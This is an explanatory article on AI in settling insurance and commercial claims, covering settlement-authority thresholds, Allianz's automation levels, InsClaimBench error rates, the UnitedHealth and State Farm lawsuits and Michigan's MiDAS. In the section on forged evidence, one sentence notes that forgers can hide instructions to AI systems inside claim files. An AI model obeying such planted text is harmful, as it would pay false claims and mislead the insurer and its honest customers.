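# AI in the final settlement of insurance and commercial claims, and senior approval above a set amount

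## How a claim is settled and who may agree to it

A claim is a demand for payment under an insurance policy, a contract or the law. Insurers and other companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to check claims, value them and, in some cases, pay them with no person involved. Most of these companies also keep an older rule that a settlement above a set sum, called the threshold, needs senior sign-off. This means that someone with more authority must approve the settlement before the company commits itself or pays. Judging this rule requires knowing the steps a claim goes through and which of them commits the company.

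### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a pipe bursts on a Sunday night in the stockroom of a small shoe shop. (The shop and all its figures are invented.) On Monday the owner finds the room flooded and telephones her insurer. The insurer opens a file and gives it to a claims handler, called an adjuster in America, who investigates, values and settles the claim. Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, a Florida insurer, describes a typical start in its leaflet for policyholders, *Assignment of Benefits*. It gives the claim a number and a severity code, routes it to a team, and has an adjuster call within one calendar day.

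The handler first checks whether the policy was in force on Sunday and whether it covers this address, stock as well as fittings, and water from a burst pipe. The handler then checks the cause. Many property policies cover a sudden burst but exclude a leak that has dripped for months, so the handler sends a plumber, who finds a split joint and no old staining. If the plumber had found rot, the insurer might have issued a refusal, which is a decision to pay nothing or less than the owner claimed.

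Next the handler values the loss. The owner claims $16,000 for shoes at their shop price and $10,500 for the floor and shelving, a total of $26,500. Her policy covers stock at cost, which comes to $11,000, and the handler values the floor and shelving at $9,400, for a total of $20,400. He subtracts the deductible, the first $1,000 of any loss, which the owner bears herself, and arrives at $19,400.

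Throughout the claim, the insurer has held a reserve, the sum it sets aside for a claim it has not yet paid. The handler entered a rough figure of $25,000 on the first day and now lowers it to $19,400. The reserve is an internal estimate and does not commit the insurer to pay the owner anything.

He offers her $19,400. She sends an invoice showing that the shelving cost $800 more than he allowed, he raises the offer to $20,200, and she accepts by email. She then signs a release, which is a promise not to pursue the claim again, and the insurer transfers the money.

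The insurer becomes bound to pay $20,200 when she accepts. Under ordinary contract law two sides have an agreement once one accepts a definite offer from the other, provided that whoever made the offer had authority to make it or reasonably appeared to. In a looser sense the insurer was bound already, since from the moment of the burst it owed her whatever the policy covered, but nobody had yet fixed the figure. An insurer can push the binding moment later by making its offer expressly subject to approval or to a signed document, and some settlements, such as those with children, commonly need a court's approval as well. Without a condition of that kind, senior sign-off that arrives between the owner's email and the bank transfer arrives too late: a manager can hold up the money, but the insurer still owes it. (Whether a message from an AI system can commit the company in the same way is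 a separate legal question.)

### The tailor downstairs

The water also ran through the floor into a tailor's workshop, and the tailor wants the shoe shop to pay for his ruined cloth. He is making a third-party claim. The Institutes' *The Claim Function and Professional Ethics*, a chapter from an American textbook for claims staff, defines this as a demand against an insured by someone other than the insured or the insurer. The shop owner's demand on her own insurer is a first-party claim.

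The two claims fall under different parts of the shop owner's policy. The insurer pays for direct physical loss to her own things under the property part. Under the liability part, as The Institutes explain, it pays on her behalf the damages for which she is legally liable, up to a limit, and defends her if someone sues. The handler who deals with the tailor must therefore also decide whether the shop owner was legally at fault for the burst. The tailor has no contract with the insurer and can take the shop owner to court if the talks fail, so his release has to protect her as well as the insurer.

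Claims between businesses outside insurance are settled in much the same way. When a customer demands compensation for a late delivery, someone reads the contract, establishes what happened, estimates the loss and makes an offer. The customer's acceptance binds the supplier, just as the shop owner's acceptance binds the insurer.

### Recommending, offering, paying, closing

People in the trade say "settling" for four different acts, and a company can give each of them to a different person or system.

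A claims handler may recommend $20,200 as a fair sum and give his reasons, but the recommendation is internal, and nobody outside the company can hold the insurer to it. California's courts separate recommendation from approval in their scheme for employees, jurors and judges injured at work. On the Judicial Branch Workers' Compensation Program's *Settlement Authority Request (SAR) Form* (2023), the adjuster enters a sum, a rationale and a recommendation. Further down the form, the approver ticks a box to grant authority for that sum, to reject it and grant something else, or to send the matter to a higher level.

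A claimant can turn a settlement offer into a binding agreement by accepting it, so the authority to agree must be in place before the offer is sent.

A payment does not necessarily settle a claim. The insurer might advance the shop owner $3,000 for a temporary floor while the two of them still argue about the shoes. Some organisations set separate limits for agreeing settlements and for making payments. PRISM, a pool through which Californian counties and other public bodies share their risks, does this for liability claims. Under its *Claims Review Committee Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), staff may agree settlements up to $750,000 above the part of the loss that the member bears itself, but may reimburse members on their own authority only up to $250,000 above that part, plus defence costs.

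A final settlement is an agreement on a sum that closes the claim, usually with a release, though insurers often pay small undisputed property claims without asking for one. Closing a claim with a release is the hardest step to undo. If the boards under a new floor rot six months later, an owner who has signed a full release will usually get nothing more. Marking a file "closed" has a much weaker effect. In the California courts' workers' compensation scheme, a "compromise and release" pays a lump sum and resolves everything outstanding, while a stipulated award can leave the worker with a lifetime right to medical care for the injury. Under the Judicial Branch Workers' Compensation Program's *Claims Manual* (2025), the administrator may close the file on a stipulated award after a quiet period, and reopens it when the worker asks for treatment again. The approver can use the request form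 to grant authority for one kind of settlement and withhold it for the other.

One person could once do all four acts in a single visit. A former casualty adjuster recalls in PropertyCasualty360's *Bring empathy to claims* (2015) that he carried blank drafts, a kind of cheque, and could settle with a claimant on the spot, up to a dollar limit.

### The ladder of settlement authority

That was the limit of his settlement authority, which is the power a company gives a person or a system to agree a settlement up to a stated sum. Companies give more senior staff higher limits. The shoe shop's insurer might allow a handler $10,000, a supervisor $25,000 and a claims manager $100,000, and leave anything larger to an executive. The shop's $20,200 claim is above the handler's limit, so he sends his recommendation to the supervisor. Passing a decision upwards like this is called escalation. If the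 supervisor agrees with the figure, she can grant him authority for this one claim, and he continues to deal with the owner.

Insurers usually keep their actual limits on settlement authority confidential. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog by a lawyer who represents policyholders, puts the limit for new field adjusters handling property damage at a few thousand dollars and for experienced ones at perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. He was arguing that insurers should raise these limits and cites no survey, so the figures are best read as one practitioner's impression.

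Public bodies are more open. The California courts' scheme publishes its whole ladder:

| New money in the settlement | Who may agree to it |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | The outside firm that administers the claims |
| $10,001 to $100,000 | The court that employs the injured person |
| Above $100,000 | A panel of four advisory committee members with no direct involvement, together with the scheme's administrator |
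| Above the level at which excess insurance begins | The panel and the excess insurer, both |

"New money" means money still to be paid, so a claim that has already cost $90,000 in benefits and now settles for a further $9,000 falls in the lowest approval level. Even at that level, the administering firm must tell the employing court at least ten court days before it finalises an offer. Since May 2023, there has been an exception for settlements that involve no new money and leave only future medical care. Any party that disagrees, at any level, can escalate the decision. Under the Judicial Branch Workers' Compensation Program, if the court does not return the form within ten court days and a hearing is scheduled, the next level up may authorise the settlement instead.

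PRISM's approval limits start much higher. Its staff can settle a workers' compensation claim for up to $750,000 in new money above the member's own share. Above that, a claims committee decides, and at least four of its members must vote in favour. On the largest claims, a reinsurer (a company that covers part of an insurer's large losses) also has a say. Once the committee has granted authority up to the point where the reinsurer's share begins, PRISM staff negotiate directly with the reinsurer for the rest.

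Approval rules can also set a single threshold. A U.S. Department of Commerce order on certain claims by its employees bars claims officers from settling for $5,000 or more until the department's lawyers have reviewed the settlement. The order does not transfer the decision to the lawyers.

Claims software now enforces many of these limits, and its designers have to choose what it counts. BriteCore (2020), a supplier of such software, counts the running total on a claim, not the size of each entry. Its example concerns reserves, on which adjusters also have limits. An adjuster with a reserve limit of $15,000 has $12,000 on a claim and tries to add $5,000. The new total of $17,000 exceeds the limit, although the addition alone does not, so the software alerts the adjuster, who can then have it email the details to the supervisor. A company that counted only new money, as the California courts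 do for settlements, would treat some claims differently.

### Authority lent to outside firms

Sedgwick, the firm at the lowest level of approval in the California example, is a third-party administrator, which handles claims for insurers or for organisations that carry their own risk. An administrator agrees settlements with its client's money, up to a limit set in its contract.

Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates insure risks, has a formal system for this kind of lending. Much of the syndicates' business comes through coverholders, which are firms, often in other countries, that may write insurance on the syndicates' behalf under a contract called a binding authority. The power to sell policies does not automatically include the power to settle claims on them. The Lloyd's Market Association's standard wording, *LMA9186A CLCA* (2023), counts a coverholder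 as a "delegated claims administrator" only if it also has delegated authority to handle claims. Other approved firms can hold the same role without selling any insurance.

According to Lloyd's *Underwriting and Claims*, Lloyd's approves a maximum level of authority for each coverholder, and the binding authority may grant less than that but never more. A coverholder that applies for claims authority must also describe the limits it sets for its own staff, including their "authority to agree final settlement of claims", and state whether it keeps its underwriting and claims departments separate. Even the highest staff limit must therefore fall within the limit in the binding authority.

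According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *CoLead Binder Claims Market Guidance* (2025), a claims agreement for this kind of business should name any administrator, state the financial limit of the authority that the insurers may delegate to it, and specify how claimants will be paid. One way to pay them is from a loss fund, which is insurers' money that the administrator controls, set at an agreed level.

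### Three degrees of AI use

AI may prepare the claim file, recommend a decision that a person then makes, or decide the claim and pay it. The German insurer Allianz has examples of all three.

Allianz's Insurance Copilot, launched in 2024 for car claims in Austria, prepares the file. It summarises claims and contracts, compares invoices with descriptions of the incident, flags discrepancies, drafts emails and suggests next steps. According to Allianz, the handler checks the information and decides on coverage and payout. The approval levels stay the same. In the shoe shop's case, the handler would get his summary sooner but would still have a $10,000 limit. The claim would still go to the supervisor, who would read a file partly written by the tool.

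Project Nemo, which Allianz started in Australia in July 2025, is an example of the second degree. It handles claims of less than 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one task, plan the steps, protect the data, check the policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud, calculate the sum and write a summary for a member of staff, who makes the payment decision. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, everything up to the human review takes under five minutes. The system now makes the recommendation, but a person still has the authority to approve it, and a sum above that person's limit still goes to someone more senior.

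In German pet insurance, Allianz's system extracts the details from an uploaded invoice, compares them with the policy and, if everything is in order, settles the claim without human review. This is called straight-through processing, or automatic settlement. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the share of fully automated claims was 49.7% in 2025.

American regulators make nearly the same distinctions, which they call support, augmentation and automation. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) uses these terms to report state regulators' survey of 194 home insurers. Only two of those insurers used an advanced model to determine the settlement amount, compared with 50 in the regulators' earlier survey of car insurers. Those counts are now out of date, but the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the regulators'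 joint body, still uses the three terms in its evaluation tool. Coverager, a trade publication, notes that an insurer may have to describe one system by different terms at different stages. For example, a program might read invoices and pay small ones on its own, but only recommend a figure for larger ones. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* reports that a speaker at the association's 2026 summer meeting classed a system that summarises claims for an adjuster as an assistive tool, and put one that routes and pays claims in a far more demanding category.

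At the third degree, the system itself holds settlement authority, as a junior handler does, and someone in the company has to write down how far that authority goes. The limit can depend on more than the sum. Allianz says that in pet insurance, cases the system is unsure about go to a person. The shoe shop's insurer could use both tests and let its system settle claims up to $2,000 whenever the policy, the cause and the invoices all match. The system would then pay for a single carton of wet shoes by itself, but the $20,200 claim would go to the handler, who would still have to take it to his supervisor.

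## How AI claim decisions go wrong

The shoe shop's insurer let its system settle claims up to $2,000 whenever the policy, the cause and the invoices all matched. The system has to read the policy correctly, identify the cause, find any exclusion and calculate the sum, and a mistake at any step can lead to a wrong payment or a wrong refusal. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make such mistakes, though mostly on invented claims. Outsiders learn about systems in actual use largely from lawsuits and official reviews, and much of what the lawsuits allege remains unproved.

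### A test of the whole decision

Researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University built *InsClaimBench* (2026) to test claim decisions, from individual rules to the sum paid. It contains 3,780 invented claim files in motor, property and health insurance. Claims experts and language models wrote the questions by splitting rules from policies and insurance law into statements that are true or false of a given file. For example, a rule about honest disclosure becomes separate statements about whether the customer told the truth, whether any omission was deliberate or grossly negligent, whether it affected the insurer's decision to offer cover, and whether the insurer knew anyway.

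Experts then wrote the logic that combines these answers into three findings: whether the contract and the claimant qualify, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers or excludes the loss. If all three favour the claimant, the insurer owes money, and a formula gives the amount.

The researchers ran six models on every file. Depending on the model, the decision on whether to pay was right in 74.23% to 80.19% of cases. When the amount also had to be right, to within one unit of currency or 0.01%, whichever was larger, the scores fell to between 47.54% and 73.15%. Kimi-K2.6 scored best on whether to pay but came fifth of six once the amount counted, so an insurer that compared the models only on whether to pay would have picked a poor one.

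All six models did worst on medical claims, where they got between 65.05% and 73.51% of payment decisions right. Kimi-K2.6 scored 86.80% on motor claims and 69.91% on medical ones. On claims they correctly found payable, GPT-5.6-Sol got the amount wrong by 5.63% on average and Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of the six, by 28.76%. None of these figures distinguishes overpayment from underpayment.

Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the case families (a family is one claim and its altered versions) without seeing the reference answers. They got 96.79% of payment decisions and 96.32% of sums right. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the experts had the individual rules and the calculation rules, while the models had the claim file but not the list of rules when deciding whether to pay. An insurer might close some of the gap by supplying that list, but the test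 does not measure how much.

These percentages may not hold in a claims department for other reasons too. Real files have missing pages and witnesses who contradict each other, while the invented files are much tidier and contain only text, with no photographs. The six models do not include the strongest available in late 2026, which may well do better. The choice of model to write the files made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them and was also tested on them, which might have favoured it, but when the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-pro write the files instead, no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.09 percentage points.

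### How small errors accumulate

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, the best score of the six. That sounds like a system an insurer could trust with small claims. But a file in this test requires about 23 rule judgments on average (86,656 judgments over 3,780 cases), and the chance of getting all of them right is much lower than the chance of getting one right. If errors fell independently, like separate rolls of a die, it would be

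0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35% of cases. In the test GPT-5.6-Sol got every rule right in 36.90% of cases, very close to that estimate.

The same calculation works less well for some of the other models. In the table below, the column for independent errors is worked out from each model's accuracy on single rules, and the remaining columns give results that *InsClaimBench* reports. (Files differ in length, which shifts the estimates by a point or two.)

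| Model | Single rules right | All rules right, if errors were independent | All rules right, observed | Payment decision right | Decision and sum right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |
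| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the most errors on individual rules but got whole cases right far more often than Qwen3.5-27B, so its errors must have been clustered. It got one property rule wrong in 76.56% of cases, and repeating that mistake makes property decisions wrong without affecting motor or health claims. Clustered errors are better for an insurer than scattered ones, because someone who finds the troublesome rule can fix it or send every claim that depends on it to a person.

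If errors are independent, a system would need to judge each rule correctly about 99.8% of the time to get every rule right in 95% of 23-rule cases. That is roughly one mistake in 450 judgments. GPT-5.6-Sol made about one mistake in 22 judgments.

Two of the human experts' reported scores are hard to reconcile. The experts judged 93.99% of individual rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, but supposedly got every rule right in 92.46% of cases. Both figures can be true only if nearly all their mistakes fell in a few cases, in which they misjudged about four rules in five. That would be a strange pattern of errors for experienced claims staff. Their scores on payment decisions and amounts do not depend on these figures and make a safer comparison.

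### The right sum for the wrong reason

A wrong rule judgment often does no visible harm. A slightly extended version of a worked example in *InsClaimBench* shows how this can happen. A patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy does not cover 2,000 of it, and another source has already compensated the patient for 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy reimburses half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 5,000 plus 2,000, or 7,000 yuan.

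Suppose a system fails to deduct the 2,000 that the policy does not cover, so it starts from 14,000 and arrives at 9,000 instead of 7,000. If the patient has only 6,500 left under the policy's overall limit, both the correct and the faulty calculation give 6,500. A reviewer who sees only that figure will correctly approve it. But the error remains in the system, and the insurer will overpay when a patient has enough of the limit left.

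In the test, the AI models reached the correct payment decision but misjudged at least one rule in 48.20% to 67.49% of all cases, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this happened in about 60% of the cases it decided correctly. The models judged every rule correctly but reached the wrong decision in 1.98% to 5.05% of cases.

The researchers asked each model about the rules, the three findings and the payment in separate requests, and did not include its earlier answers in later requests. A model that misjudged a rule but still reached the right decision may therefore never have used that rule. The figures do show that a model's answer on payment often disagrees with its answers on the rules. A manager who approves a settlement because the sum looks right has learned little about how well the system understands the policy, and a convincing explanation of the sum may have little to do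 with how the system arrived at it.

Checking outcomes also misses habitual errors. One rule in the property cases concerns whether the contract excludes a particular expense. GPT-5.6-Sol got it wrong in 44.00% of all property cases, and in 43.91% of those where it made some rule error but reached the right decision. An insurer that investigated only its wrong decisions would have missed many of these mistakes. The rule is hard because, in the benchmark's logic, an exclusion defeats a claim only if the excluded circumstance is present, it has the required connection to the loss, the exclusion is legally valid, and no exception restores the cover.

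The models were least accurate on what happened and why, one of the three findings that lead to a payment decision. They scored between 70.21% and 75.58% on it, while the human experts scored 97.61%, their best result of the three. The plumber who visited the shoe shop answered a question of this kind. Yet errors about the event led to a wrong payment decision less often than other errors did. When GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged the event or its cause, its payment decision was wrong 42.25% of the time, compared with 62.63% when it misjudged whether the contract and the claimant qualified.

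### When the facts change

Evidence arrives piece by piece, and some of it comes late, as the shoe shop owner's invoice did. The researchers imitated this by changing facts in a base file to reverse the answer under a chosen rule, while leaving unrelated facts as they were. In the shoe shop's file, a similar change would be to add a second letter in which the plumber reports old staining behind the joint.

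Across 3,405 pairs of original and altered files, the models often missed what followed from the change. When the change reversed the correct finding, models that had got the original file right got the altered one wrong 28.57% to 39.98% of the time. Some errors appeared only at the last step. Among pairs where a model judged every changed rule correctly and had the original sum right, it still gave the wrong sum for the altered file 8.69% to 18.89% of the time. Each model read the altered file afresh, so these errors did not come from repeating an earlier answer.

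Some alterations reversed a finding without changing the correct sum, for example by adding a second reason to reject a claim that already failed. Among these pairs, when a model gave the right sum both times, it still misjudged a changed finding in 27.41% to 68.03% of cases, depending on the model. Each percentage is based on only 111 to 147 pairs and could easily change by several points in a larger sample. A company that tests its system by editing a few old claims and checking only the payments would miss these errors.

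### Tests on policy clauses and real claims

InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 meeting, tests fewer steps of the same work. As *InsClaimBench* describes it, a model must use the facts of a case and the clauses of a policy to reach a verdict on the claim. This suits an insurer that wants advice on coverage and leaves valuation to its handlers, but is much less useful to one that lets a system pay claims. In the Fudan and Nanjing researchers' test, requiring the right payout as well as the right verdict lowered accuracy by about 6 points for the model that was best at determining payouts and by about 27 for the worst.

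Fewer tests use real claim files. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used millions of past warranty claims to adapt existing language models to read an account of a fault and recommend what to do about it, as a first step for the adjuster. They assessed the recommendations with automatic measures of similarity in meaning and with human evaluators, and concluded that training on past claims brings a model's output closer to real operations.

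This is useful evidence about a drafting tool, but it does not cover decisions about money. Similarity to past practice is also an awkward standard for claims. If handlers habitually refused a repair that the warranty covered, a model that learned to refuse it would score well. To check whether its system is right, and not merely consistent with its staff, an insurer needs experienced people to decide a sample of real claims again without seeing the original answers, as the four experts did with the invented claims.

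### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The best-known dispute over an AI claim decision concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American health insurers, recounts that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate sued the insurer's parent company in November 2023, and other patients and their families have since joined as plaintiffs. They say the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off care. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

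The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these refusals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People who write about the case often report the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the refusals that were appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, so on these numbers alone the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

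Patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not, although some with good cases, such as a 91-year-old recovering from a broken leg, may not appeal. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of refused nursing-home stays were eventually approved if the patient appealed, and that the figure was 97% for requests handled by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. Both figures are alarming, but the difference between them is too small to give more than a little evidence of whether nH Predict made matters worse.

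ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* cites an October 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company may have changed other things at the same time, such as its policies or how it rewarded staff. The court ordered it to hand over older records partly so that the plaintiffs can compare the periods before and after 2019.

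The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted, or risk discipline. If so, employees had a reason to agree with the program whatever the patient's doctor said, and its accuracy is only part of the problem. When the suit began, UnitedHealth said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly every allegation but admits that an affiliate insured Lokken, that his records show the fractures, and that he received no cover for services after the refusal.

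No court has decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful refusals. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed but dismissed most of the others (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether nH Predict was meant to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The plaintiffs have yet to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. That request is due by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under an order issued in May (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court gave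 the plaintiffs' experts more time and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The same September order let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that second-guess a price filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth is using it to contest the plaintiffs' theory of damages. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid premiums for a promised process of claims review, that the company replaced this process with nH Predict, and that members therefore overpaid. If a court accepts this, an insurer could owe money even to customers whose claims it decided correctly.

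A rule requiring senior sign-off on large settlements would probably not have helped Lokken. Such a rule applies only when the insurer is about to pay a lot, and stopping his cover reduced what the insurer paid.

### Delay and race in the State Farm case

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of a claim for damage to her roof. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, she and a second homeowner mainly allege that the insurer's automated screening of claims subjects Black customers to more suspicion, and so to more paperwork and longer waits, than white customers.

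The plaintiffs' main evidence is a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black respondents were 39% more likely to say they had to submit extra paperwork, and white respondents were more likely to say they received their money within a month. In September 2023 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue under the Fair Housing Act and dismissed the rest. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish that State Farm discriminated.

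The survey records what customers experienced, so it cannot show whether a difference between the groups came from software, adjusters, the kinds of damage people had, or several of these together. Separating these causes would require State Farm's own records of which claims its software flagged and what happened next. The allegation still points to a failure that the tests above cannot detect, since *InsClaimBench* scores the decision and the sum but not how long the claimant waited. A family that waits five months under a leaking roof has been badly served, even if it receives the correct amount and the payment file shows no error.

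### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The clearest proof of large-scale failure comes from Michigan, though it involves a state benefit scheme and older technology. In October 2013 the state's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply satisfactorily, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

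Some of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and drew benefits in March would then appear to have been earning in March while claiming to be out of work.

The agency stopped making automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Of 22,427 cases that the system had decided alone, 93% involved no fraud. A fuller review, completed in 2017, found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 automatic findings were wrong. It also covered about 22,600 cases in which an employee had taken part, and about 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% is a poor measure of how much difference the employees made. Even with an employee involved, the process produced far too many false accusations. In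 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had accused.

MiDAS did this damage through simple errors. Its designers treated a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty and a failure to respond as an admission, and the software applied both assumptions tens of thousands of times before the agency stopped it. An adjuster who made the same assumptions would have got through far fewer files, and a colleague might have objected.

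### Forged evidence

A system can also apply every rule correctly to a claim file that contains false evidence. The invented files in *InsClaimBench* contain evidence that establishes each answer, so a model never has to check whether an invoice is genuine. Real claims departments have always had to do this, and image generators have made it harder. Someone who has had no flood and has no stockroom can now claim $1,800 for wet shoes by generating a photograph of soaked boxes from a few typed sentences and using another program to make a matching invoice.

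Many forgeries are simpler than that. Insurers use the term "shallowfake" for a real picture or document altered with ordinary editing software, such as a photograph of another person's wrecked car with the customer's number plate added. Allianz's British business said in 2024 that such cases had risen 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting number of cases, since a rise from five to twenty is also a 300% increase.

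Expense claims, which employees make against their own companies, give a more recent indication. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found that September, compared with none the year before. AppZen profits when companies worry about fake receipts, its customers may not be typical, and the figure covers only the forgeries its software caught. The increase is still fast, and a receipt for a business dinner is no harder to fake than an invoice for shelving.

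Forgers can target the software as well as the human reader by submitting files with hidden text that gives instructions to any AI system that processes them.

Insurers can use detection software, ask for the original image file, which records when and where the photo was taken, or check an invoice with the firm named on it. None of these is certain to work, and a check that looks for traces left by current image generators may miss images made by newer ones. In the shoe shop's case, the plumber inspected the pipe in the wet stockroom himself, so a faked photograph could not have misled him. His visit cost money and took most of a morning, and insurers leave out this kind of step when they let a system settle small claims in minutes.

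## Choosing which decisions AI may make alone

A company that lets a system settle claims has to accept some wrong decisions, but it can choose which kind. The shoe shop's insurer could let its system both pay and refuse claims up to $2,000. Or it could let the system only pay claims, and send a handler every claim the system would refuse. Many insurers say they use the second arrangement, and much of the law on automated decisions favours it.

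### Why insurers automate payment first

When a system pays $1,500 for shoes that never got wet, the insurer loses the money. It can find the payment in its accounts, decide how many such losses to accept, and switch the system off if there are too many. But if the system refuses to pay a shop owner $1,500 for shoes that really were ruined, she bears the loss. She had no say in choosing the system, and she may need the money for rent, while the insurer would hardly notice the same amount.

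An insurer also has more financial reason to catch wrong payments, which lower its profit, than wrong refusals, which raise it unless the claimant objects. Few object; the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed. An insurer that judged its AI system by spending on claims would therefore favor one that refused too often. Sending refusals to a person gives that person a chance to notice the wrong ones.

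The reasoning overlooks the effect of wrong payments on customers, who eventually pay for them through their premiums. In a liability claim, a wrong payment can also hurt a particular customer. If the system pays the tailor for a burst that was not the shop owner's fault, she has a claim on her record and perhaps a higher premium next year. She might well want a person to review who was at fault before the insurer pays in her name.

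Sending a claim to a person also makes the claimant wait longer. A system that can only pay or escalate never refuses anybody, but it can leave some people waiting for weeks while it pays others in minutes. The plaintiffs allege something close to this against State Farm. Fraud alerts have the same effect. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that a system at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, a count that does not separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. An insurer that automates only payment should therefore measure how long escalated claims wait and how many it eventually pays in full.

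### Low payments

The handler in the shoe shop's case refused part of the claim by first offering $7,100 less than the owner had asked for. Valuing the stock at cost accounted for $5,000 of the difference, his own estimate of the floor and shelving for $1,100, and the deductible for $1,000. The insurer's records would show only that the claim was paid. Yet $800 of the difference was a mistake, and the owner recovered it only because she had an invoice and sent it.

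A system can safely subtract the deductible because it is a number printed in the policy. Valuing stock at cost depends on reading a clause correctly, and the price of shelving is a matter of opinion. Permission to "pay" covers all three decisions unless someone narrows it. A system that may pay but not refuse could send $50 for a valid $1,800 claim, and the insurer would count it as a payment rather than a refusal.

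A narrower permission would let the system settle a claim alone only when it finds that the insurer owes the full amount claimed, subject to the deductible and any fixed policy limit. Suppose the owner claims $1,900 for a carton of shoes and the system values them at $1,500. After the $1,000 deductible, the system would pay $500 at once and send the disputed $400 to a handler. The insurer should not ask for a release with that first payment, because an owner who signed one to get her $500 quickly would give up her claim to the other $400.

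This works less well when the claimant names no figure. Injured people often wait for the insurer to make an offer. The insurer can then only compare a low offer with what it has paid other people, whom it may also have underpaid. That is a good reason to leave such claims with handlers even when the likely sum is small.

### American rules on claims

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their basic rules on claims are much older than current AI. Many states base these rules on the *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) that is binding only where a state enacts its own version. The unfair practices it lists include refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, failing to attempt a fair settlement once liability is reasonably clear, and forcing people to sue by offering them substantially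 less than they go on to recover in court.

Under the model law, an insurer commits a violation if it does one of these things flagrantly, or so often that it amounts to a general business practice. The second test matters for software because a system that misreads an exclusion will do so on every claim to which the exclusion might apply, and the insurer would have trouble calling that an isolated lapse. A handler who misreads the same exclusion may do so a few dozen times a year, which the insurer could attribute to one employee's mistake.

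In December 2023 the association added a model bulletin about AI, which creates few new duties. NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that regulators may investigate any use of AI "to make or support actions and decisions" that affect consumers, which includes systems that only recommend a decision. The bulletin also calls for a written programme of controls that fits the risk. To judge that risk, an insurer should consider the nature of the decision, how much harm it could do, and how much people take part in the final decision. NAIC lists the states that have issued the bulletin, including Illinois, Iowa and Maryland.

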